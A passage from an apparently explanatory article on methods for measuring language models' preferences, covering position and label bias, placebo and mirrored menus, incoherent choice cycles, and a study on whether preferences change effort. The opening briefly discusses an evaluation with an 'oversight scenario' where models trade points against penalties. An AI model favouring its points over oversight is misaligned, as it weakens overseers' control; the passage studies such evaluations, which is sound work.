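The option labelled 3 always comes last and is worth the most points, and the study doesn't mention any shuffling. A model that keeps answering 3 could be following the instruction to maximise points, ignoring the penalty, or favouring that digit or the last position. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers didn't change with severity in any scenario, which fits all of these explanations. The condition with a severity of 0 checks whether a model reacts to the mere mention of a penalty, but it isn't a placebo menu because the three options still differ in points.

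A placebo version would give every digit the same points and no penalty. If a model still chose 3 nearly every time, its refusal to trade points away in the original version would be much weaker evidence about its priorities.

A fixed bonus for 3 couldn't explain why a model avoids 3 more as the penalty grows, because the bonus is the same at every level. But it could change the severity at which the model switches away from 3. In the oversight scenario, GPT-4o's estimated probability of choosing 3 falls to one half at a severity of 7.3, and each extra level lowers its log-odds by 0.57. A bonus of one logit would account for about 1.8 levels, so GPT-4o's switching point without the bonus would be about 5.6. Comparing switching points between models therefore requires checking for this bonus or assigning the points and penalties to letters in random order.

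### When the study randomises order and estimates the bias

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, handle order much more carefully. They asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. One experiment offered shorter and longer versions of the same task, another offered questions to answer, and a third offered professional tasks from 44 occupations. The models tended to avoid tedious work and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. They favoured questions that invited the kind of reflective essay they write when they can choose any topic.

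The order of the options was random in every trial. For the questions and professional tasks, Wang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley-Terry model with one position term for each model and dataset, and they report preference scores with the position effect removed. That effect was often large. For Llama 3.3 70B on professional tasks, it reached 964 Elo points (the scale used to rate chess players), or about 5.5 logits in favour of the first option. Models that reasoned before answering had a smaller average position bias (101 Elo points, against 417 for the others).

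Some models favoured opposite positions in the two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, tended to choose the question listed second but the professional task listed first, so a placebo built from questions couldn't be used to correct its choices between tasks. Placebos within each dataset could still show whether the same position term describes both close and easy choices.

The position term accounts for position bias in the preference scores, but not in every other result. Wang and colleagues measure incoherence by counting circular choices among sets of three options, using the raw answers. If each pair appears in a random order, a model that always picks the first option will produce a cycle in a quarter of these sets, even though it follows a simple rule. More capable models produced fewer cycles on professional tasks, but without the strongly biased models, the correlation with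 capability was only −0.25 and no longer statistically significant. For questions, the correlation remained at −0.60.

They prefer the unfiltered results because circular choices are incoherent whatever their cause. That is reasonable for measuring how reliably a model chooses, but the unfiltered results don't show that more capable models have more coherent underlying values. They also fit the curves for tedious tasks without a position term. A strong position bias would pull those curves towards an even split and hide an aversion to tedium, so some of the increase in aversion among more capable models could come from weaker position bias.

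A placebo couldn't show why models prefer the reflective questions. A language model wrote those questions by working backwards from other models' essays, while the questions in the other categories came from people. Models might prefer the topics or the way a language model phrases a question. Testing this would require writing the same questions in both styles.

### When a preference doesn't motivate

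Even a utility that passed every test of order might only describe how a model answers questions about pairs of options. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models first chose between outcomes such as policies or numbers of people and animals saved. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94% of held-out choices on average.

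The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing the outcomes.

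| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for maximum effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and larger differences in utility didn't raise it. The other rows show that the models could produce better or worse work, and that the judges could tell the difference. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026), a blog post about the study, argues that we should assume these models have no desires unless other evidence appears.

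The judges saw each pair of entries in both orders, but for the choices that produced the utilities, the methods section specifies only a fitting procedure taken from Mazeika and colleagues. Placebo and mirrored menus could therefore strengthen the first half of the study by showing how much the rankings depend on labels. They probably wouldn't change the main result, because outcomes from the top and bottom thirds should be far enough apart in utility that a label bonus would rarely reverse their order.

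A reader of the blog post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did change the quality of the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The change in quality shows that the models took the sponsor's text into account, but it may result from training specifically to resist harmful requests. A conscientious human translator might work equally hard for two charities while preferring one. The study had no human comparison group, so it is better evidence against preferences that act as incentives than against preferences of every kind.

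### Questions to ask about a published utility claim

- Did each option appear under every label and in every position? If not, no later analysis can fully separate the option from its presentation.
- How large is the placebo premium compared with the claimed preference? A premium of one logit matters little beside a preference of ten logits, but it could reverse one of half a logit.
- Does the model respond to clear differences between options? A good placebo score combined with nearly even splits everywhere suggests that it responds to very little.
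- In what share of mirrored pairs does the model choose the same option, and do the conclusions hold for the remaining pairs?
- Is the claim about the order of preferences or their strength? Claims about strength also need a test with a third option, and a check that the estimate doesn't depend on which menus the study used.
- Does the estimate survive a change of wording? Each wording needs its own placebo and mirrored menus.
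- Does the estimated utility predict anything the model does outside the menus?
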